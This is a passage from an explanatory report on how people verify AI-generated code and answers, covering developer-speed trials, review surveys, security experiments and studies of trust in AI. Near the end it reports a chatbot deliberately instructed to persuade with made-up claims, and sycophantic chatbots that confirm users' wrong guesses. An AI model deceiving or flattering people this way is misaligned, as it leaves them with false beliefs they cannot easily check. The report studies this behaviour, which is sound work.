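Someone who sees 22.4% for 2022 and 9% for 2025 might conclude that checking has become much quicker. The two studies measured different things:

| | Copilot study | METR's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled the time | The programmers themselves | People watching the recordings |
| Main tool | Inline suggestions | Chat and an agent in Cursor |
| Typical task | A 12-minute exercise | Two hours of work on a familiar project |
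| What the percentage covers | Checking suggestions | Reviewing AI output and cleaning it up |

METR's figure includes editing, so the closest match in the Copilot study is the 34.3% for checking and editing together. The two studies differ even more on this comparison.

The length of the tasks explains part of the gap. Five minutes of checking is 25% of a 20-minute exercise but about 4% of a two-hour task. The programmers also differed in how often they had AI output to check. Copilot displayed 1,024 suggestions in the 21 sessions, or roughly one every 15 seconds, and each could prompt the programmer to stop and read. METR's developers asked for help when they wanted it, and they did not use AI at all in about 16% of the recorded tasks where they were allowed to.

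The people labelling METR's recordings could not tell when developers were thinking. They labelled time with no screen activity as idle, and developers had somewhat more idle time when they could use AI. Some developers may have been thinking about the AI's code during that time, and others may have been taking a break.

Both studies probably undercount checking, though it isn't known by how much. Running a suggested function to see whether it works is checking, but both studies counted it under testing and debugging, a separate category that also covered code people had written by hand. The Copilot study also allowed only one label for each segment of the recording, so if someone checked a suggestion and then started typing, the whole segment counted as typing.

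### The 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) published the results that February. Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
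| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so these results alone do not rule out a small slowdown. METR still thinks AI probably sped developers up by more than estimated, because of the tasks and people missing from the experiment.

A randomised trial can only compare the tasks that developers submit to it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be so painful.

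For example, if AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of ten equally long tasks and by 90% on the other two, the average saving is 22%. But if the developer withholds those two tasks from the experiment, the measured saving will be only 5%.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Participants sometimes ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard for them to say how long each had taken.

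This is a good argument about the direction of the bias, but not about its size. Some developers report very large speedups, but METR warns that such reports can be unreliable, as its own first trial showed. METR calls the new data very weak evidence for how much the speedup has grown. Still, the 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers who needed them less than most, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a current figure.

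### Timing the checks on an agent's work

Coding agents make checking time harder to measure because a developer may check an agent's progress occasionally while it runs, read some of its code when it finishes, and leave the rest unread until something breaks.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded the screens of ten developers who used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. It warns that the time each window was in use is only a rough measure of how long developers spent monitoring the agent or reading code. A developer may leave the agent's window open while looking elsewhere, which overstates monitoring time, or read a page of code without touching the mouse, which understates reading time. Eye tracking would help with both problems but would not show whether the developer had understood the code.

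There are few good measurements of how long programmers spend checking the work of coding agents, so most of the evidence is self-reported. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 67 engineers gave usable answers about how they had lost time when using coding agents. Verifying the output was mentioned by 18%, and wrong or low-quality output by 49%. These complaints overlap, because part of the time lost to bad output is spent discovering that it is bad, so the 18% figure probably understates the burden of checking.

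In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026), one developer reported generating about 65,000 lines of code in five days. Two weeks into the review, the developer still had not opened some of the files.

### What programmers report about their time

Surveys reach far more people than recordings do, but it is easy to read too much into their answers. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 eligible engineers took part both times. They rated how AI changed the time they spent on six activities, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more). By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code. The balance between creating and verifying code had also shifted towards verification, a statistically significant change.

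The averages don't show that these engineers spent more hours checking. Among people who answered both times, the score for reviewing code rose from 2.93 to 3.16, where 3 means "about the same", but the increase was not statistically significant. The score for testing rose from 2.52 to 2.77, which is still on the "less time" side. On average, they thought they spent about as much time reviewing code as they would without AI, a little less time testing it and far less time writing it. With less time spent writing, checking can take up a larger share of the working week without taking more hours.

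For *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 practitioners recruited through open-source communities. Among frequent AI users, 84.3% reported no reduction in the time they spent reviewing code, which Afroz and colleagues see as a sign that AI moves effort from writing to reviewing. But "no reduction" includes everyone who noticed no change. Only 25.1% of frequent users said they contributed to more code reviews, although this was higher than the 9.8% among people who used AI less. The question also covered all code review, including code that colleagues had written by hand. The survey is reasonable evidence that AI has not made reviewing quicker, but much weaker evidence that AI has made it slower.

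Two companies with a commercial interest in the subject report a heavier checking burden. One is Sonar, which makes SonarQube, a program that automatically checks code for bugs and security problems. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 59% of 1,149 people who had used AI in their jobs said that reviewing, testing and correcting AI output took moderate or substantial effort. Thirty-eight percent said that reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, while 27% said it took less.

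Sonar (2026) headlined its press release with the claim that only 48% of developers verify AI code. The 48% are those who completely agreed that they always check such code before committing it, which means recording it in the project's history. Another 27% somewhat agreed, and it would be odd to say that they don't verify their code. Sonar also found some of its respondents on its own user forum, and thanks them in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). People who join a forum about a code-checking product may care more about checking than most developers do.

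Harness, which sells a platform for building, testing and delivering software, commissioned a survey of 700 engineers and managers at large companies (Harness, 2026). Of these, 81% said that developers have spent more time on code review since adopting AI tools. This is a much stronger result than Vella and Blincoe's, perhaps because agents had become more common in the meantime. The difference may also be partly because some respondents were managers, who would have been describing other people's time.

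Harness also reports an estimate that about 31% of developers' time goes on "invisible work", which covers fixing bugs and switching between tools as well as reviewing AI code, so it doesn't measure checking alone. Computer Weekly's *Software developers shift to AI code reviewers* reports that when Harness asked in the same survey where AI caused the most friction, 53% named reviewing AI-generated code and 52% named fixing subtle bugs in it. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer.

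Sonar concludes that companies need automated verification, and Harness concludes that they need better ways to measure engineering work. Each company offers the kind of product it recommends. Their respondents may still have answered honestly, but the companies chose the questions and which answers to put first.

### One small function and the checks people use

The time a check takes says little about whether it will find the error. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that returns the last *n* items of a list, and the AI writes this in Python:

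```python
def last_n(items: list, n: int) -> list:
    return items[-n:]
```

The function is easy to read and its types are correct. A negative number in a Python slice counts from the end of the list, so `items[-3:]` selects everything from the third-last item onwards. `last_n([10, 20, 30, 40], 3)` correctly returns `[20, 30, 40]`.

The function returns the wrong result when *n* is 0. Minus zero is zero, so it returns `items[0:]`, which is the whole list. If a shop's website used this function and the owner chose to display no recent orders, the page would display all of them. A type checker would not flag this, because the result is still a list.

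Whether anyone notices depends on how they check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, asked researchers who write code, mostly at American universities, to describe one occasion when they had used AI for programming and how they had decided that the output was acceptable. They analysed 506 accounts from the summer of 2025. The table gives the share that mentioned each check, along with what it would take for that check to catch the error in `last_n`:

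| Check | Share of accounts | What it takes to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | Trying *n* = 0 |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% | Looking at the result for *n* = 0 |
| Reading the code | 19.4% | Working out what −0 does in a slice |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 8.9% | Looking up how slices treat zero |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% | Having a known result for *n* = 0 |
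| Asking the AI to explain | 2.8% | An explanation that mentions zero |
| Using unit tests | 2.8% | A test with *n* = 0 |
| Asking a colleague | 2.0% | A colleague who thinks of zero |

Any check on the list can catch the error or miss it. Running the function takes a few seconds with either *n* = 3 or *n* = 0, but the hard part is thinking to try zero. Someone could reread that line for 15 seconds, the average for a deferred suggestion in the Copilot study, and still not see the problem.

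Unit tests are small programs that call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are no better than manual runs at finding this error, since a test with *n* = 3 also passes. But writing tests encourages people to think about edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a function should handle, such as zero or an empty list. A test also stays in the project and will catch the same mistake if someone reintroduces it.

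The 2.8% may be a little low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people explicitly wrote and treated "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of tests. Still, 28.7% of the respondents said they regularly use unit tests, so many people who know how to write tests did not mention any when describing how they checked the AI's code. Testing is also harder for researchers than for most programmers, because researchers often write code to find out something nobody knows yet and may not have an expected result to put in a test.

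The respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the AI's output. These ratings were not reliably related to the checks they reported, but were more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own programming. A researcher who tried `last_n` once with *n* = 3 might feel as sure of it as one who had tested *n* = 0.

Professional developers report more thorough checking. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and asked how they usually validate AI code. Manual review was the most common answer (78.1%), followed by automated tests (46.0%) and checking documentation (45.3%). In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey about coding agents, 63% of developers said they compare the agent's code with the requirements and 56% said they inspect the changed lines.

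Professionals may well check more than researchers do, but the gap is exaggerated because the questions differed. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to describe a single occasion in their own words, and people can easily leave out something they did. Jahan and colleagues asked about usual practice and offered a list of methods, so respondents may have ticked some they use only occasionally. Their answers were also somewhat inconsistent. Only 3.6% answered "rarely" or "never" when asked how often they verify AI code, but 10.2% chose "rarely validate" from the list of methods.

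Fourteen of the 20 developers they interviewed said they test AI-generated code before keeping it, but only four of those 14 mentioned checking edge cases. If the other ten test only the ordinary case, they would run `last_n`, see the right three items and accept it.

This one-line test would catch the error:

```python
assert last_n([10, 20], 0) == []
```

A corrected function could return `items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]`, which counts forward from the start of the list and gives an empty list when *n* is 0. It is harder to read than the original, so a reviewer who judges by appearance might prefer the version with the bug.

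## When programmers accept wrong code

A bug like the one in `last_n` reaches users only if a programmer accepts it and nobody catches it later. Few researchers have planted errors to count how often this happens. Most have compared the finished code of people with and without an assistant, or recorded how people react to suggestions.

### Security mistakes with and without an assistant

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five small tasks in which it is easy to make a security mistake (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, 2023). Most were students, and about seven wrote code for a living. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to have an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without one. The assistant ran in a separate window, and participants could copy its answers into their own. Everyone could search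 the web and had up to two hours.

The researchers graded every answer by hand. The table shows how many people gave a fully secure one, with the counts worked out from the paper's percentages:

| Task | With the assistant (33 people) | Without it (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Sign a message (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files only from a permitted folder (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
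| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Write out a number with commas (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The group with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. One participant's work on the folder task shows how this can happen. The participant asked the assistant for a function that opens a file, then asked it to refuse files outside the folder `/safedir`. The assistant added a check that the path started with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted the result. In outline, the code did this:

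```python
def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The function opens `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses `/home/report.txt`, so it passes the two tests that most people would think of. But `..` in a path means "go up one folder", so `/safedir/../home/report.txt` passes the check and opens `/home/report.txt`, which the function should refuse. A secure version works out where the path leads before checking it.

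Another participant did test the assistant's code, which signed messages correctly and passed the tests but was still insecure. Testing whether a function signs messages does not show whether an attacker could forge the signature.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. People whose encryption code was insecure rated how strongly they agreed that it was secure, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. Those with the assistant averaged 3.5, and those without it averaged 2.0.

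Perry and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistant's users wrote "significantly less secure code", which slightly overstates their results. When they pooled the five tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, they got p = 0.056, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually require p to be below 0.05. The same kind of analysis found no significant difference on any single task after they corrected for running several tests. For the database task, they write that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of people without it wrote code that an attacker could exploit, but their table gives the second figure as 21%. If 21% is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance.

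The assistant probably made people's code less secure on these tasks, but 14 people are too few to say by how much. Some of the harm may also have happened without anyone accepting insecure code from it. Some people who solved the folder task securely had found the method by searching the web, and the researchers suspect that the assistant's users searched less. Still, two of the researchers watched the recordings to find the source of each mistake, and found that the assistant had contributed to at least as many mistakes of every type as the participants had.

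### A smaller effect in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Lost at C* and found much less cause for concern. They gave students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and a small mistake can let an attacker take control of a program. A random half of the students could see inline suggestions from a smaller version of Codex. In the 58 programs the researchers analysed, students with suggestions produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without them.

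The researchers also found that 63% of the bugs in the assisted students' code were in code the students had written themselves and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted. Whether the suggestions were safer than the students' own code depends on how much of the code came from suggestions. If half of it did, the suggestions had fewer bugs per line than the rest, but if a fifth did, they had more.

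The results may differ because the conditions did. Perry and colleagues gave participants two hours for all the tasks, while Sandoval and colleagues gave them two weeks and supplied 12 tests. The mistakes also differed in how easily a test could expose them. A program that mishandles memory will sometimes crash, which alerts the programmer to a problem, but a weak cipher still encrypts and decrypts messages. The encryption and signing tasks also required people to know which library or method was safe. Someone who doesn't know that can do little except trust the assistant's answer or look it up.

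In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the experiment and adds that people make so many mistakes in C anyway that an assistant's effect may be hard to detect. He thinks the result could be the opposite for web code, where the typical mistakes are different. Because both groups wrote plenty of bugs, he also warns that code can be no worse than the control group's and still be unsafe.

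The two studies overlap only on C, where their results roughly agree. But nobody in the earlier table copied the assistant's output directly for the C task, because the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, so this agreement is little evidence of what happens when people accept wrong C code. Also, only 58 of the 105 students who signed up for the shopping-list study produced code to analyse. If different kinds of people dropped out of each group, the comparison is less fair than the random assignment made it.

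### Planting wrong lines among real suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, directly measured students' acceptance of wrong code. They built Clover, an editor extension that works like Copilot but suggests one line at a time, using the much newer Gemini 3 model. They programmed it to occasionally suggest a line that did not fit what the student was doing, such as `count--` (subtract one) when the student needed `count++` (add one). The students did not know it would do this.

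In the study, 55 students in an introductory Java course at Temple University had an hour to work on the rainfall problem, a standard exercise. On average, they accepted about 18 suggestions unchanged, accepted and immediately edited another 18, and ignored 36. Students failed a planted check if they accepted the wrong line without immediately editing it.

Students who accepted a larger share of suggestions by pressing Tab failed a larger share of the checks. The correlation was ρ = 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the students ranked in exactly the same order on both measures. Part of this correlation is built in, because a student who accepts every suggestion also accepts the planted errors, while one who accepts none passes every check. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that heavy users of Tab are careless.

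Suppose Dina accepts 80% of the real suggestions and 40% of the planted ones, while Emil accepts 20% and 10%. Dina fails four times as many checks as Emil, yet both are half as likely to accept a planted line as a real one. In a class of students like these two, the correlation would be very high even though they were all equally good at telling planted lines from real ones. To measure that ability, a researcher would have to compare how often each student accepts planted lines with how often they accept real ones.

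Viewing time avoids this problem, because a student can look at a line for a long time and still accept it. Students who waited longer before acting on suggestions failed somewhat fewer checks (ρ = −0.26). With 55 students, a correlation of that size is borderline statistically significant. The average wait of 12.2 seconds is a long time to read one line, so students may have spent some of it thinking about the exercise or looking elsewhere.

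Students who failed more checks tended to hand in programs that passed fewer tests, but the correlation was weak (ρ = −0.17). Hutchison and colleagues suggest that some students accepted suggestions quickly and then ran the program to see whether they worked, which may partly explain the weak correlation. Students who ran their code more often did tend to fail more checks. A student who accepted `count--`, saw a wrong total and fixed it a minute later failed the check but handed in correct code. Checking this way is reasonable when a run takes seconds and the output shows the error, but it would not have helped with the folder function.

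### A human partner, an assistant and the name on the patch

People might accept an AI assistant's code without much thought because they treat all help that way. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared help from a human partner with help from Copilot at Saarland University. Twelve students worked in six pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with an early version of Copilot and thought aloud. They had 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a Python password manager.

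The researchers divided the recorded speech into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, then classified how each episode ended. They labeled an ending "trust" if the person accepted the help without fully understanding it, for instance by saying "Fine with me". The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as with a human partner.

The evidence is weaker than that ratio suggests. One person did the labelling, although four others cross-checked a sample. The 336 episodes came from only 13 sessions, so one or two unusually trusting students could have shifted the result, and the statistical tests treated the episodes as independent. People can also ask a human partner to explain something, which was hardly possible with that version of Copilot. The researchers did not record how often the trusted code was wrong. In many cases Copilot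 suggested a command that saves changes to the database, which most of the students had forgotten, so they were better off accepting it even if they didn't understand it.

In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who heads the research group, attributes the reduced scepticism to a degree of complacency. The paper also lists limited time, the lack of any consequences for errors and the effort of checking as possible explanations.

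*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the supposed author of a change affects how people review it. In the experiment, 37 students reviewed six patches (small changes that fix bugs) to a real Java project while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers labeled some patches as the work of a senior developer paid $100 an hour and others as the work of a developer paid $40 an hour. The experiment included no AI assistant, although one sentence of the paper describes a comparison between Copilot and a human peer.

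Students accepted 54% of the patches labeled as a senior developer's and 57% of those labeled as a junior's, a difference well within chance. But they paid more attention to the relevant code when they thought a senior developer had written it.

Neither study shows how labeling a patch "AI" would affect programmers' judgment of it. Yabesi and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which developers preferred patches they thought a person had written. The Saarland students seemed to question Copilot less than each other. Both could be true, because a stranger's patch in a review is different from a suggestion that appears in the middle of a line you are writing. But it would be rash to say that programmers generally trust AI code more or less than human code.

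### Comments and expertise

Comments are notes that explain code to human readers and don't affect what it does. Like tidy formatting, they make code look more plausible, but they can also help a reader find a mistake. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) tested whether comments make people use more of an AI's code.

The researchers recruited programmers online and kept 173 after removing low-effort answers and people who appeared to have sought outside help. Nearly half were IT professionals. Each person spent up to ten minutes on a JavaScript puzzle, then saw a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments, and could revise their own code. The researchers measured how similar the final code was to the AI's, ignoring comments.

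People who saw comments ended up with code more like the AI's (p = 0.027). Expertise made no significant difference, and comments had about the same effect on experts as on beginners. Together, comments and expertise account for only about 5% of the variation in how much of the AI's code people adopted, as calculated from the paper's statistics.

All of the AI's solutions were correct, so this experiment can't show whether comments lead people to accept wrong code. Experts who copied more of a solution were making a good decision. Comments might make people accept more code whether or not it is correct, or they might help people recognise good code and reject bad code. Telling these apart would require repeating the experiment with some wrong solutions, ideally including a few whose comments describe what the code should do instead of what it does.

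In the security study, where the assistant's output could be wrong, participants with security experience copied 9.2% of its outputs on the encryption task, and those without it copied 22.4%. On the database task, the figures were 6.7% and 25.3%. The two groups hardly differed on the signing and folder tasks. So experience did not make people more cautious on every task, perhaps because people learn about particular dangers. For example, someone who has heard many warnings about unsafe database queries may never have come across the trick with `..`.

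Experts can also be too suspicious. In *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* (2024), 76 software engineers at Google took a ten-question exam on the company's rules for writing Java. For every question, they could use Google's chatbot Bard at one stage and ordinary documentation at another. Engineers with more expertise were more likely to reject Bard's help, and they sometimes lost marks because they didn't use it to correct their own mistakes. On questions about a piece of code, where the documentation gave no direct answer, access to Bard raised the scores of novices but not of experts.

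The engineers averaged 4.89 out of 10. Bard averaged 7.5 when the researchers gave it the full questions and answer options, so most engineers would probably have done better by copying its answers. They couldn't easily do that, because the exam site stopped them from copying the options into Bard.

### Trust and time pressure

On the folder task in the security study, people with insecure answers averaged 4.0 for trust in the assistant's security, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. This may mean that trust led people to accept wrong code, in which case lowering it might help. But Perry and colleagues asked about trust after the work was done, so people may have trusted the assistant more because they believed, often wrongly, that they had succeeded.

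Gardella, Bolton and Riggs (2026), in *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers*, asked about trust beforehand as well. Their 27 beginners worked with Copilot in two 20-minute blocks, solving as many of eight short Python tasks as they could, with bonuses for the top scorers. The data are from 2023 and 2024, so the study used an older version of Copilot than the one available when the paper was published.

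Trust before a block did not predict how many suggestions people accepted during it. Each extra point of trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 1% fewer acceptances, and the data are compatible with anything from 10% fewer to 8% more. After the block, trust stayed roughly the same among people who had solved about three tasks, fell among those who had solved fewer, and rose among those who had solved more. The Google engineers relied on Bard more as the exam went on, even though they reported trusting it less.

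Gardella and colleagues suggest that trust mattered little because accepting a suggestion carried almost no risk. Participants could run ready-made tests and undo anything that failed, so even someone who distrusted Copilot risked little by trying its code. If that is right, trust might matter more for work without tests, where accepting a suggestion is riskier.

In this study, each additional suggestion accepted was associated with a score about 2% higher. The Clover result seems to point the other way because Clover deliberately supplied wrong lines and counted who accepted them. Here, Copilot was good at short beginner tasks, and participants could not move on until their code passed the tests, so most of what they kept was right. Part of the 2% also arises because people who get through more tasks see more suggestions and have more chances to accept one.

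None of these experiments compared the same work with plenty of time and with too little. Everyone in the Copilot experiment worked against the clock, so it can't show what the time pressure did. The eye-tracking study varied urgency only by labeling patches, and students had the same ten-minute limit whatever the label. They spent longer on patches marked as high priority (449 seconds on average, against 406) and rated them higher in quality, but accepted them at about the same rate. Reviewers may take a "high priority" label to mean that the change matters, while a real deadline leaves them less time to look at it, so the two could easily have opposite effects.

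### What carries over to professionals and newer models

Only the Clover study planted wrong suggestions from an assistant and recorded who accepted them. The others provide less direct evidence:

| Study | What the researchers recorded | What it can show about accepting wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues; Sandoval and colleagues | Mistakes in finished code, and where they came from | How much wrong code survived, but not how much people saw and rejected |
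| *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It* | Exam scores and use of the chatbot | The combined effect of taking wrong advice and rejecting right advice |
| Yabesi and colleagues | Verdicts on patches by supposed human authors | How people review code, but with no AI involved |
| Welter and colleagues | What students said while working | An attitude from which wrong acceptance might follow |
| Gardella and colleagues | Acceptances and tasks solved | Little, because right and wrong suggestions count the same |
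| Li and colleagues | Similarity to the AI's code | Nothing directly, because the code was always right |

The two security studies used models that are now very old, including one that answered in JavaScript when asked for C. The shares of insecure answers in the first table therefore don't show how current models perform. People missed the mistakes because they checked whether the code worked, and insecure code often works. That may still happen with newer models. They may make such mistakes less often, but when they do, a reviewer still has to think of trying `..`.

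It is less clear whether professionals would do better than students. Professionals have more to lose, and colleagues or security tools may catch what they miss. The developers in METR's trial rejected more than half of what their AI tool produced. But professionals also work on projects too large for anyone to know completely, where whether a line is correct can depend on a file they have never read. The Google engineers, who were professionals, were tested on multiple-choice questions about style.

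All of these experiments also used small pieces of code. The planted errors were single lines, and most of the tasks called for one short function. A student who overlooked `count--` could have caught the mistake by reading one line. The result is little help in estimating how often an experienced developer would miss a similar mistake among several hundred changed lines.

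## When people accept wrong answers

A student who accepts `count--` instead of `count++` can run the program and see that the total is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom or a historical event can't test the answer this way, and may not discover a mistake until they look the answer up, ask someone who knows, or act on it.

### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still decline to answer when they are unsure but an AI's answer is available. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details, so a model trained mostly on online text tends to invent them. The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got these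 questions wrong almost every time.

Some participants had access to the AI's answers and others did not. In the first four experiments, those with access could choose whether to ask the AI, and in the last one its answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, but lost nothing for answering "I don't know".

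| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Said "I don't know": no AI, AI | Answered correctly: no AI, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36%, 6% | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44%, 3% | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17%, 1% | 28%, 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21%, 2% | 33%, 17% |
| 3 | No | 32%, 2% | 28%, 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41%, 8% | 27%, 16% |
| 4 | No | 35%, 1% | 27%, 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39%, 7% | 27%, 14% |

People got far fewer questions right with the AI than without it, so some of them must have swapped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. If they had used the AI only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", they would have got about as many right as before. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants were also much more confident with the AI, rating their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 without it.

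Payment partly reversed the effect. Paid participants with the AI asked it less often than unpaid ones (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in experiment 3) and got more questions right. They also said "I don't know" more often in experiments 3 and 4, but still far less often than people without the AI. Judging by the averages in experiment 3, paid participants lost about 3 cents over the six questions if they didn't have the AI and 36 cents if they did.

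Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile if you have more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants with the AI in experiment 2 reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate answering was worthwhile. Their mistake was to believe the AI. Telling them to say "I don't know" whenever they felt unsure would not have helped much, because they did not feel unsure. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but the results can be explained without a change in that threshold.

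The researchers chose questions meant to make the model fail, and participants couldn't have known this. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the questions right. People used to an assistant that is usually right have a decent reason to believe it, so these results don't show how often people end up wrong in ordinary use.

### Cognitive surrender

The film questions were hard to check without looking something up, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that people could check in their heads. They studied what they call cognitive surrender, or adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task while still doing the reasoning yourself.

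The puzzles were of a kind that tempts people into a particular mistake. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory, and about two-thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give and briefly explain the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. Those who could consult it did so on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People without the AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right where its answer was right and 31.5% where it was wrong.

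The 79.8% overstates how much harm the AI did, because many people would have given the same wrong answers on their own. When the AI was wrong, participants consulted it and followed its answer on about 42% of puzzles (52.8% × 79.8%), but their accuracy was only 14 percentage points lower than without it. So people would probably have been right without the AI in only about a third of the cases where they followed its wrong advice.

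The AI was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it did slightly better overall, getting about 51% of the puzzles right. Their confidence rose from 65.3% to 77.0%, a larger increase than in their accuracy.

The pattern still appeared in two further experiments, one that added time pressure and one that added payment with feedback on each puzzle. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

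"Surrender" describes how someone thinks, but these results are mostly about the answers people gave. A person who copied "10 cents" without thinking and one who checked it badly both count as having followed wrong advice. Like Fok and Weld, Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

### Assistants that are wrong every time

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop listening to an assistant after it has been wrong four times in a row depends on whether they learn that it was wrong.

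In the first three of the four experiments, students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI. On the first four, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered.

The researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. The experiments therefore show how much a deliberately misleading assistant can influence people, which may be more than an ordinary assistant would when it makes a mistake.

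In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them switched to the AI's answer if the AI had been right on the previous four, and 61% switched if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, students never saw the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%. These numbers are so high partly because each student had been very unsure about the fifth question.

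The third experiment was a harder test. The fifth question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many gave up their right answer:

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
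|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students learned to discount an assistant that kept getting things wrong, but they also learned to trust one that kept getting things right. That trust is sensible, although an assistant with a good record can still be wrong. Two-thirds of these students then gave up an answer they had been nearly certain of when the assistant disagreed.

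Programmers often get this feedback from tests and crashes. People who ask for advice about their diet or career may wait years for it, and even then may not know whether the advice was to blame.

### When the assistant agrees with you

A chatbot can also leave someone with a wrong belief without saying anything false. Many chatbots are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what the user seems to believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another sequence.

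Suppose you guess "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot replies with 8, 10, 12. This fits your rule, but it fits the true rule as well. To see how much it should change your mind, you can use Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this example if your rule is true ÷ chance of it if the other rule is true)

Suppose your rule allows 10 sequences, the true rule allows 1,000, and you assume the chatbot picks at random from the allowed ones. The chance of seeing 8, 10, 12 is then 1 in 10 under your rule and 1 in 1,000 under the true one, so the odds in favour of your rule go up by a factor of 100. Your reasoning is correct, but your assumption is false because the chatbot chose the example to suit your guess. A random sequence of even numbers would have broken your rule 99% of the time.

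When the chatbot gave sequences from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with GPT-5.1's default behaviour, close to the 8.4% who found it when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm people's guesses. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable.

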